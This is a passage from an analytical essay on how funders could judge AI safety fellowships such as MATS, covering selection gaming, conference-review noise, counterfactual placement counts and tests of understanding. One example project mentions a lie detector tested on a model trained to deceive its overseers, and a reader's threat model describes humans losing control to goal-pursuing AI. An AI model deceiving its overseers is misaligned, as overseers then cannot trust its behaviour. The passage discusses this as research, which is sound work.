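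The comparison covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on the NIH. Azoulay and his co-authors weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed afterwards. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number that reached the top 1 per cent by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

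HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something original. It also gave them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more than the NIH's grantees. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that the results may not apply to less talented scientists. This seriously limits how far the results apply to AI safety, where most mentees are newcomers. The lesson probably applies better to a programme with a long record, or to a few exceptional alumni, than to 100 new fellows on a three-month programme.

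HHMI's money also came with conditions. About 15 per cent of the scientists lost their appointment at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second, which depended much more on what they had published. Reviewers looked at only five papers that each scientist had picked, so they had little to gain from publishing many minor ones. The study therefore supports judging outcomes late and by their quality, and has no bearing on whether to examine what people understand. It also suggests that a funder would need to wait several years, because the HHMI scientists' output began to exceed the others' only four or five years after their appointment. A funder who had checked after two years would have concluded that the generous terms made no difference.

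### Applicants who learn to look right

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how a worker divides her time once hired, while Habryka is more worried about who applies. Kidd had argued that a fast-growing field could protect its quality by keeping standards high at advanced programmes and among funders. In the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka replied that it couldn't, because the people kept out would stay, believe the field owed them money or a position, and learn to present themselves as whatever the selectors wanted. Nearly every way of judging talent would then become less reliable. In the worst case, he said, these people would organise to worsen the field's judgement so that they could get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

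He also compared it to a market for lemons, the economists' term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers then pay only an average price, so the sellers of good products leave. In AI safety, the strongest newcomers might stop bothering with fellowships if a place on one no longer set them apart.

Kidd replied that he might be naive about how easy it is to adjust standards. But in his own work on selection he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the bar, and he said MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. He accepted that the pressure might come later, or might act on the whole field rather than on MATS in particular. He also thought the universities' troubles were a nuisance but hadn't destroyed them.

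This answers only part of the argument. Kidd would notice applicants who complained or campaigned, but an applicant who has learned to look like a good candidate gets in and has nothing to complain about. Habryka told him that MATS was the central target of such efforts, so its staff would be poorly placed to see them. Habryka may be right, but his theory is hard to refute, because the staff would report that all was going fine whether they had selected well or fooled themselves.

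A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that a programme is choosing better people. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are suitable, and a test passes 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 10 per cent of the rest. It passes 170 people, of whom 47 per cent are suitable. If money and prestige then attract another 2,000 applicants, none of them suitable, the same test passes 370 people. The pass rate has fallen from 17 to 12 per cent, so the programme looks more selective, but only 22 per cent of those who pass are suitable. This happens even if nobody cheats or practises for the test. If the newcomers did practise, the share of suitable people would be lower still. A stricter test would help if it were stricter about the qualities that make applicants suitable.

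The best evidence would be each mentor's ratings over the years. Habryka asked whether MATS had these, because he suspected that average ratings had risen only because more mentors now wanted skill in machine learning and nothing else. Kidd basically agreed. The rise therefore doesn't show that mentees have become better in the ways Habryka cares about, or that they have learned to fool anyone. Habryka would have a much stronger case if a mentor who had used the same form since 2022 now gave lower marks for knowledge of AI safety.

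His argument also undermines his own position just as much. If ambitious applicants will learn to look like good engineers, they will learn to look worried about extinction once that gets them in, and learning the standard arguments is probably quicker than learning to code.

### What a conference paper still shows

Of the outcomes funders might count, papers have changed the most in recent years, mainly because the conferences that accept them have grown so fast. One of the largest, the machine-learning conference ICLR, publishes its reviewers' scores. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed first-round scores from five years of the conference, ending with ICLR 2027, whose papers were reviewed this autumn. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to simulate which papers would get in if the conference accepted the top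 32 per cent by average score. They define a paper's quality as whatever a large number of independent reviewers would agree on.

| Conference | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviewers | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top tenth that miss out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
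| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the early part of this decline. Reviewers' scores for any one paper were no more spread out in 2025 than in 2023, but fewer papers stood out and more had average scores close to the acceptance threshold. Most of the sharp drop in 2027 came from the conference using a coarser scale and fewer reviews per paper. A future conference could reverse some of that.

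Other evidence suggests that acceptance was already rather arbitrary before the flood of submissions. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice sent some of its papers to two separate committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed about 25.9 per cent of these papers in 2014 and 23.0 per cent in 2021. Since the conference accepts only about a quarter of papers, each committee must have rejected around half of what the other accepted. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and finds that when one reviewer prefers the first of two papers, an independent reviewer agrees 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

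Reviewers' scores after discussion have not become noisier, at least up to 2025, possibly because discussion repairs the damage. Arbuzov and colleagues doubt that explanation, because reviewers who gave low scores mostly raise them towards the others' scores. When the team simulated this movement without adding new information about the papers, the accepted list got worse. But real rebuttals often contain new information, so the simulation may be too pessimistic.

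AI has made conference acceptances even harder to interpret. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis which found that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. Only 9 per cent of the papers had more than half their text written by AI. These figures depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a passage, and AI-written text doesn't mean that AI did the research. ICLR (2025) allows authors to use AI but rejects papers that rely on it heavily without disclosing it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICML, a third large conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 per cent of submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken its rules on AI. A funder counting acceptances would have recorded those papers as failures, regardless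 of their quality.

AI safety funders didn't cause any of this and can't do much about it. Even if all of the roughly 2,000 research fellows training in 2026 had submitted a paper to ICLR, they would account for only 5 per cent of the papers. The problem is therefore mostly noise, which does different damage from gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a funder should attach less money to a measure as it becomes noisier, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

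The noise in acceptance decisions matters most for judging individuals and small programmes. In the 2027 simulation, a paper in the top tenth is accepted about three times in four, and a borderline paper about four times in ten. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of which kind of paper a mentee wrote. But a programme that submitted 20 papers could expect about 15 acceptances if all were in the top tenth and about eight if all were borderline, and chance would seldom cancel out a difference that large. The acceptance rate could therefore still be informative for a programme as large as MATS, but not for a new one with three papers.

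The acceptance rate is more informative than the number of acceptances, because a team can keep resubmitting a paper. If its chances stayed the same each time, a borderline paper would have a 78 per cent chance of being accepted within three attempts, compared with 98 per cent for a paper in the top tenth. A funder who counts only acceptances misses much of the difference between the two, and gives programmes a reason to spend their mentees' time on resubmission. Resubmission may explain why publishing can seem easy to the Cambridge organiser even though good papers are being rejected more often. In *Two Buckets* the organiser names conference papers and career switches as the measures programmes have, and doubts that programmes should optimise for either.

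A paper is also weaker evidence about the person who wrote it than it used to be. When AI agents can do much of the work, a mentee with a sound idea and a mentee with a patient supervisor may submit papers that look equally competent. A funder could still learn a lot by asking for a few of the best papers and reading them, as HHMI's reviewers do. But that takes someone who can judge whether the research was worth doing, and funders count papers partly to avoid making that judgement.

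## What placement and publication figures show about programmes' effects

A funder may be unable to tell what a programme achieved from its job and paper counts, even if they are accurate. This is because some mentees would have found the same jobs without the programme, and some of the jobs would otherwise have gone to others who would have done them just as well.

### Two questions about a placement

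Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 mentees take jobs in AI safety, and so do 60 of 100 near-miss applicants. If the two groups were equally promising to begin with, the programme brought in 20 people who wouldn't otherwise have got there. Now suppose that half of those 20 posts would have gone to someone equally good. The field has then gained the work of 10 people. If the programme cost $2 million, its funder paid $25,000 for each placement but $200,000 for each addition to the field. (This may be too harsh, because someone who narrowly misses one job may find another in AI safety.)

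The comparison with near-miss applicants can also overstate a programme's effect if both groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose employers will hire 140 of these 200 people with or without the programme, and without it would hire 70 from each group. The programme makes its mentees more attractive, so employers hire 80 of them and only 60 of the others. The gap is 20, as before, but the programme has only moved 10 jobs from one group to the other.

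Which of these stories is closer to the truth depends on whether the field has too few good candidates or too few jobs. If 80,000 Hours is right that suitable candidates are scarce, a programme that produces one more does add something. But employers short of supervisors can take only so many juniors, so a newcomer who gets a junior post may well be keeping another out.

The outside evaluator who audited 17 training programmes in 2026 found that none had published anything on whether its mentees' posts would have been filled as well without them. The closest evidence the evaluator found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that employers had not otherwise been considering 15 people it had headhunted, but those employers might still have found somebody just as good. The evaluator suggests asking hiring managers one question each time they hire a programme's graduate: who else was in the final set,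 and what would you have done without this candidate?

Mentees who start organisations create jobs instead of competing for them. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If he's right, MATS deserves some credit for every job at Apollo, and counting him as one placement among 100 greatly understates the programme's effect.

### What the programmes publish

An evaluator who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes reviewed 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. An AI tool did the first search for published figures, and the evaluator checked each one against the programme's own page. None of the 17 had published a comparison group, although nearly all reject most applicants. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, two put caveats beside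 their headline figure, and one published its full cost per outcome. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' own accounts of it.

Some of the most impressive figures appear in promotional material, where readers would not expect an explanation of the method. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a governance fellowship, gives a figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but does not define such a role or give the number of graduates.

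BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows 342 people who took one of its courses. Judging by their applications and CVs, 18 of them already worked on AI safety when the course accepted them. By early 2024, after a survey and a search of people's online profiles, BlueDot counted 123, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to work in AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner or making them more effective. The people whose careers BlueDot most clearly claims to have changed are therefore at most 6 per cent of participants.

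The evaluator noticed that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details. By contrast, AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. Kidd thinks the camp did this because its fundraising had mostly failed, and he thinks richer programmes had less need to. He may be right that large funders see more than the public does. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and wasn't in the audit, published an impact assessment soon after the audit and said the audit had prompted it. ML4Good had already used the assessment in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

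### What alumni say

MATS has published more outcome figures than most programmes. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 78 per cent, or about 56 people, were working on alignment, either at an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

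The true figure is probably somewhat below 78 per cent. Generation's *Why our job placement numbers just went down a bit on purpose* explains that graduates who haven't found work are less likely to answer a follow-up, because they are discouraged or have less to report. Generation trains people for ordinary jobs in 17 countries, so its graduates differ from MATS's in many ways, but discouragement presumably affects both groups similarly. Generation still gets answers from 73 per cent of graduates one to two years after they finish. It says that tracking them costs less than 1 per cent of what it spends on each learner, which AI safety programmes could afford. A programme can also look up where its alumni work without their help, and MATS said at the time that it was separately doing this for each of its alumni.

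MATS also reports that 78 per cent of survey respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68 per cent had published any alignment research, so the 78 per cent must refer to a smaller group, perhaps 38 people. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and MATS doesn't say how many chose it. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, which anyone can write without a fellowship. In answer to a separate question, 10 per cent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

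The evaluator was most struck that 30 per cent of survey respondents would have joined MATS without a stipend. People that keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the programme's effect. That suspicion is reasonable, although being keen doesn't get anyone a mentor. Kidd has said that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find a better option in AI safety. If so, following them up and comparing them with participants should show a large gap in MATS's favour, so he has a strong reason to want the comparison.

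A few alumni thought MATS had done them some harm. One had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70 per cent confident that this was an improvement. A funder would count this person as an ideal success, since the programme apparently changed the direction of their career.

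When MATS surveyed alumni again in late 2025, it got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. According to an unsigned analysis of the replies, successful alumni were more likely to take part, so the results give an upper bound on what the programme achieved. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three, which together make up most of the help mentioned, make a candidate more visible or more credible to employers. That can lead an employer to hire a better person, but it can also lead them to hire one good candidate instead of another, and a placement adds least in that case.

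### Papers from different cohorts

Publication rates are even harder to interpret than placement rates, because papers take time. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers by alumni of several cohorts. Of the 75 alumni whose last cohort was the sixth, 57 (76 per cent) had published since, compared with 12 of 87 (14 per cent) for the ninth. The sixth cohort had had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months, so the difference alone does not show that the programme got worse.

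In the same analysis, the best predictor of later publication in an applicant's file, for the two most recent cohorts, was what the applicant had already published. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who didn't, the statistical model picked the right one about three times in four, but it was tested on the same small groups it was built from, so it would do worse on new applicants. A programme can therefore raise its publication count by admitting people who have already published, even if it teaches them nothing.

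### Who counts as still in the field

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compares programmes using LinkedIn profiles instead of the programmes' own data. Clay went through 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos, and found that around 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. He calls this figure directional because he produced it quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. It leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to list it.

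Clay observes that the average fellowship's placement rate, 80 per cent, is similar to that of MATS. If that is right, the placement rate does little to distinguish MATS from other programmes, even though MATS admits a far smaller share of its applicants than most do. Perhaps nearly everyone keen enough to enter a late-stage fellowship stays in the field for a while, whichever one they attend.

Programmes could also easily claim the same person, since 139 of the 647 people in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship. If every programme counts everyone who has passed through it, a funder who adds up their placements will count many of these people more than once. About 11 per cent of people did another fellowship afterwards, and at ERA 20 per cent did. Clay finds this inefficient, though one reader replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three. That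 is fair, but a second fellowship isn't a job, and a careful count should keep the two separate.

Clay calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" among the questions his data might help answer, and has asked for collaborators to work on it. The data include no rejected applicants, so anyone studying this question would first have to find a comparison group.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

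Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tries to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, though the main investigator, Sam Holton, worked independently of them. Holton compared what 101 participants in three online camps published before and after attending, excluding work from their camp projects. Holton also used a survey that 24 of 249 people answered.

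| Whom Arb counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| First-time authors who also had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, and plausibly changed career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Those four respondents as a share of everyone, if the camp was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

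The highest of these estimates is 13 times the lowest. Arb thinks 7.9 per cent is the most reasonable and expects a future camp to turn 5 to 10 per cent of its participants into new researchers. A camp with 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 would then spend $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. At 1.6 per cent, a $300,000 camp would spend nearly $190,000 per new researcher.

Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised by several clear cases of people who changed direction. But without a comparison group, Arb can't say how many people with no research experience would have started publishing on AI in those years anyway. Arb also did not try to judge the quality of the research. Even so, a funder learns more from a range this wide than from a single placement rate, because the range shows how much the result depends on the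 definition.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the admission line

An evaluator can address this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which researchers have used to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators. A programme takes the scores it gave past applicants and finds out what each person was doing 18 months later. The share working in AI safety will probably rise gradually with the score. If the programme itself makes a difference, that share should also jump suddenly at the admission cutoff.

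This works only if people just above the line are much like people just below it. They probably are, because selection is imprecise. One senior researcher who rated the same juniors twice often changed his ratings by a point or more out of ten, and *MATS fellow selection* found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

The programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up most people's jobs and papers online. The evaluator would fix the definitions in advance and have someone classify the jobs without knowing who got into the programme. Applicants gave their details only for admissions, so a programme would also need their consent or another legal basis to reuse those details. Kairos is building a database of participants and applicants who have agreed to share their information, which would make this easier.

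The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose that 60 per cent of mentees and 45 per cent of near-miss applicants end up working in AI safety. A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Most cohorts are much smaller. A course with 30 mentees and 30 near-miss applicants could reliably detect only a gap as wide as 60 per cent against 25 per cent. MATS, with about 120 offers and 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, would have roughly an even chance of detecting a gap of 60 per cent against 45 per cent. To reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points, it would need around 1,500 people in each group.

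These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. Looking for a jump at the line takes more people, because only those near the line provide much information and the analyst also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score. Most programmes would therefore have to pool several cohorts, or pool their data with other programmes, and a result pooled across programmes wouldn't show which one had produced the effect. A small study that found no difference wouldn't show that a programme had no effect, but a hostile reader would probably take it that way, which may be one reason programmes haven't volunteered.

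Some near-miss applicants also join a fellowship later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and some people MATS turns away surely go to other programmes. Comparing near-miss applicants with accepted ones would therefore show what one programme adds when many others exist. That programme's funder needs to know this, but the comparison could make every programme look weak even if losing all of them would badly harm the field.

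### Objections to the comparison

Someone who works with ML4Good objected that a comparison with near-miss applicants would miss the people who matter most. ML4Good's fifteenth-best applicant is about as good as its sixteenth, but the programme exists mainly for the best three, who it expects will often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and no near-miss applicant resembles them. The evaluator replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference to those near the admission cutoff.

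That reply is right about the chance of entering the field, but a programme could still do more good through its best applicants. Suppose the best applicant would do 50 times as much good as an applicant at the admissions cutoff, and the programme raises the best applicant's chance of entering from 90 to 95 per cent and the other's from 40 to 60. Measured in researchers like the applicant at the cutoff, the first gain is worth 2.5 and the second 0.2. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are close to these. The evaluator accepts that the design is better for deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 than whether it should exist.

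Others pointed out that choosing people is itself a service, because an employer that trusts MATS's judgement can skip some of its own screening. Even a programme that changed nobody might therefore save the field a good deal of time. The evaluator agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. But if that were the main benefit, a funder could get it more cheaply by paying for a good selection process and publishing the results, without funding three months of stipends and office space. The months of work are worth paying for if they reveal something that applications don't. Employers who put most trust in having worked with a candidate seem to believe they do.

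When a commenter with a background in global health proposed admitting one cohort of MATS partly at random, Kidd objected on practical grounds. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own mentees, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. He thinks AI may reach human level within a few years, so wasting a good mentor's summer would be a serious loss. MATS's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

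The evaluator's design uses decisions that mentors have already made, so these reasons not to randomise, though fair, don't apply to it. The 18 months have already passed for applicants from 2023 and 2024. Mentors' choices do complicate the analysis, because each research group ranks its own applicants and MATS has no single admission cutoff. An analyst could compare the last person each group accepted with the first it put on the waiting list, and combine the results across groups.

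MATS mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, and Kidd doesn't claim that all its mentees would otherwise have stayed out. A study that checked everyone once, after 18 months, would miss this effect if applicants who narrowly missed a place had caught up by then. The study could instead record when each person started their first job. Starting six months earlier might matter a lot if AI is developing as fast as Kidd expects, but might make little difference over a 30-year career.

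### After the placement

A placement figure records whether someone had a job at one point in time, so it can't show that they left six months later because of a bad manager, unsuitable work or a partner who disliked the new city. A resident at Constellation who spent the summer of 2026 among many AI safety organisations saw a fair amount of burnout there. One fellow resident had been close to making a major life change to work on AI safety, but quickly burned out and went back towards a more conventional career.

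In a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 59 per cent reported burnout, 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. People who are struggling may have been more likely to answer a survey on the subject, and the survey doesn't show how many left. The resident suspects that workload is only part of the problem. In the resident's view, people who believe they are helping to prevent a catastrophe find it hard to justify resting, and those in the Bay Area often live with colleagues.

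A programme that places 80 people who stay for one year on average produces 80 years of work. One that places 50 people who stay for three years produces 150, but it looks worse in every report that counts placements. Checking on alumni after three years would correct this at little cost. It would also show what happened to those in less settled positions. In the 2024 survey, 29 per cent of MATS alumni were doing independent research, and one who had tried living on short-term grants found it too stressful to continue.

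A count of people working in AI safety also depends on which jobs it includes. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows worked at the leading AI companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. A funder who thinks those companies are the main source of the danger might want to exclude these fellows from the count.

### What this means for a criterion of understanding

These weaknesses don't show that understanding would be a better criterion. The figures for jobs and papers are weak mainly because nobody has published a comparison group, and nobody has published one for understanding either. MATS had no comparison group when its mentees reported that their research taste had improved. People who care enough about AI risk to work for no stipend would probably have kept reading about it, arguing about it and looking for jobs even without a programme.

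Rejected applicants' understanding would also be harder to measure than their employment. An analyst can find out where they work without contacting them, but testing their understanding requires persuading them to sit an assessment for a programme that turned them down. A commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. That would cost $17,000 for two groups of 170 people, and interviews would cost several times as much. The people who refused would probably differ from those who agreed.

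A programme's effect on understanding, if anyone measured it, would have the advantage of needing no correction for whether someone else would have filled a mentee's post. A mentee who takes a job may keep somebody else out of it, but learning to explain a threat model doesn't stop anyone else from learning it too. However, most people need a post before their understanding can do much good, so any estimate of that good would still need the correction.

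Funders can still use placement figures to spot possible problems. If a full-time fellowship with strong applicants places hardly any of them, something is probably wrong, because people that capable should find work even if the fellowship taught them nothing. But a funder can't conclude from placement rates of 90 per cent at LASR Labs and 70 per cent at Talos that LASR does more good, or even that it is better at getting people jobs.

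## Whether understanding can be assessed fairly

A funder who wants to reward programmes for what their mentees understand needs a way to test it. Different examiners would have to give the same mentee similar marks, and coaching shouldn't raise the marks much. A mentee who argues well for a conclusion the examiner rejects should still do well. People in AI safety have proposed several tests, mostly as exercises for mentees or ways to screen applicants rather than ways to judge grants.

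### The candidate tests

Banerjee suggests that fellows write down why AI poses an existential risk, without looking anything up, to help them notice which of their beliefs they have taken from other people. Of all the proposals, this one tests most directly whether someone has a threat model, but it shows little about whether they can choose a research project.

One reader of his essay replied with their own threat model. The reader argued that if people built something that was smarter than any human, pursued goals, learned from experience and was cheap to copy, humans would be unable to compete with it and would eventually lose control of their future. Learning from experience was an important part of the argument, because nobody could then predict what the system would turn into. The reader added that comparative advantage, the economic principle by which less productive people can still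 gain from trade, would not help because the owners could copy the system until it did all the work.

One examiner might give this answer high marks because its premises are explicit and it anticipates an objection. Another might mark it down for saying too little about whether people could build a system whose goals match theirs, a question other readers soon raised. A mentee could also memorise an argument this short in an afternoon. To check for this, the examiner could change a premise, for example by supposing that each copy cost a billion dollars, and ask what follows.

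Banerjee also suggests studying a senior researcher's writing for perhaps five hours a week, until one can predict what that person would say about a new question and why. This would be the easiest test to mark. The researcher would answer new questions in private, the mentees would predict the answers, and anyone could count the matches without deciding who is right about AI. But a mentee could do well with no views of their own, and a programme that knew which researcher to expect could drill its mentees in that person's opinions. A funder could make drilling harder by using several researchers who disagree. It could also ask for the reasons behind each answer, but then someone would have to judge them.

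The participant who attended two MATS cohorts proposed that applicants answer some basic questions without the internet or an AI model, such as why a system trained by reward might come to seek power, or why humanity might get only one chance to make advanced AI safe. These questions would quickly identify anyone who had never thought about the subject. A commenter who wanted MATS to give more weight to applicants' long-term promise still thought the questions would be easy to game. Because they are few and standard, mentees would learn the answers the week before. Mentees would then at least know the arguments, but the examiner couldn't tell whether they could use them.

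An interview can assess a mentee's research strategy more directly. The interviewer asks what the mentee's project is for and what result would make them give it up. A mentee building a lie detector for AI models might say she would stop if it failed on a model trained to deceive its overseers. The interviewer can then ask why that model is a good stand-in for a dangerous one, and a mentee who has only rehearsed her first answer will struggle. A year later, the funder could check whether mentees whose stopping conditions were met did stop.

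Interview results also depend on how skilled someone is at being interviewed. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, notes that performance varies with nerves and the time of day. He adds that research taste is especially hard to judge in newcomers, since almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas. At a workshop in 2015, an organiser told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, but he later worked for several of the field's research organisations.

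A funder could instead ask experts to rate mentees' work, as MATS has done for years. In the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS alumni graded mentees' research plans and gave a median mark of 76 out of 100. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another of MATS's unsigned analyses of its selection process, compares reviewers' marks for such plans in three later cohorts with mentors' ratings of the same people. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, and the marks were almost unrelated to whether people later published.

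The lowest of these correlations came from the cohort with the most ambitious marking scheme. Perhaps its reviewers judged whether the research would reduce risk, while mentors cared more about how well the mentee carried it out. If so, the marks contain exactly the information a funder lacks. But they could also be mostly noise. To find out, MATS would need two reviewers to mark the same plans independently. Even a reliable mark would partly reflect the mentor who shaped the plan, and teams wrote some of these plans.

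### What AI writing tools do to a test

For its summer 2026 programme, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37 per cent of 2,104 applicants had at least one answer that Pangram rated as very probably AI-written. Pangram flagged about half the answers to questions on technical governance. Pangram makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT to correct their English, so the true share could be lower.

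MATS also gave some of these applicants a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 people took it and MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2, compared with 64.4 for applicants in the top grade and 53.2 for those in the next. Applicants who misused AI could therefore expect a top mark, and their score alone would not reveal the misuse. Mentors chose only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 people in the top grade, so flagging worked for those MATS caught, but nobody knows how many it missed.

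An unsupervised essay on why AI is dangerous would be at least as easy to delegate, because AI models have been trained on all the standard arguments. A funder would have to require mentees to write the essay in a supervised room or discuss the subject live. That is simple for a fellowship whose mentees all work in one building, but much harder for a remote programme like SPAR, whose mentees could read an AI model's suggested answers on a second screen. The remote programme's marks would therefore be less trustworthy or harder to obtain.

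### How physicists test understanding

Physics teachers have had a working test of conceptual understanding for more than 30 years. It grew out of work by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes at Arizona State University, who asked students simple questions about motion and had them answer in their own words. They used the most common mistakes as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, and gave versions of it to more than 1,000 students over three years. They interviewed some of these students to check that they read the questions as intended, and confirmed that a group of graduate students agreed on every answer.

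Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer developed this into the *Force Concept Inventory* (1992), which originally had 29 questions. In one, a heavy truck collides with a small car. Each exerts the same force on the other, but many students answer that the truck exerts more. The question needs no calculation, so a student can't get it right by putting numbers into a formula. The wrong answers are also informative, because each corresponds to a common misconception.

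The test revealed a weakness that ordinary exams had missed. When Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave his class an early version, many students who could solve difficult textbook problems got the simple questions wrong. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught them or how they really thought about such things. Critics of AI safety programmes suspect a similar weakness in mentees who can write a paper but can't explain its purpose.

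Teachers could now use the test to compare ways of teaching. Richard Hake's *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods* (1998) gathered results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took the test, or its predecessor, before and after the course. Hake calculated each course's gain by dividing the average improvement by the largest improvement possible. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mostly on lectures and standard problems, had an average gain of 0.23. In the other 48, students spent time working through concepts and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, and the average gain was 0.48. With these gains, a class starting at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent in a traditional course and 69 per cent in an interactive one.

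Hake asked teachers for their data rather than assigning students to courses at random, and he acknowledged that teachers with good results were more likely to respond. Still, few traditional courses came near the average gain of the other courses, and gains were almost unrelated to how much students knew at the start. No funder of AI safety training could make such a comparison today, because no two programmes give their mentees the same test.

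The stakes were also low, because teachers mostly used the inventory to check whether their own methods worked. They also tried to keep the questions from circulating. If a department's budget had depended on the marks, somebody would probably have started coaching students on specific questions, such as the one about the truck and the car.

### Agreement with the examiner

Halloun and Hestenes could write an answer key because physicists agree about mechanics. No such key exists for the danger from AI, so examiners may give marks for agreeing with them. Some of the proposed questions have this problem. For example, "Why could a system trained by reward come to seek power?" assumes that it could, so a mentee who thinks this unlikely has to argue the examiner's side or risk losing marks. The participant who proposed that question also proposed a fairer one, about why something smarter than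 humans would be very dangerous "or why not".

MATS scored applicants on how closely their ordering of AI risks matched a reference ordering. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors chose 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants closest to the reference and 3.8 per cent of the fifth furthest from it. The analysis recommends keeping the score as a screen because it is effective and takes few resources. But the score may predict mentors' choices because people who know more about AI safety tend to reach an ordering like MATS's, or because mentors prefer applicants who think as they do, so its success can't show that it measures understanding rather than agreement.

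Examiners' opinions of a research topic can also affect how they judge the person working on it. One commenter on the evaluation of newcomers observed that many AI safety researchers think some of their colleagues' work is useless or even harmful. The commenter thought it reasonable to hold a choice of topic against a senior researcher, but wanted examiners to set it aside as far as they could when judging junior ones. That is good advice for judging technical skill, but it is hard to follow when judging research strategy, because choosing a topic is a large part of that skill.

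### Marking the argument instead of the conclusion

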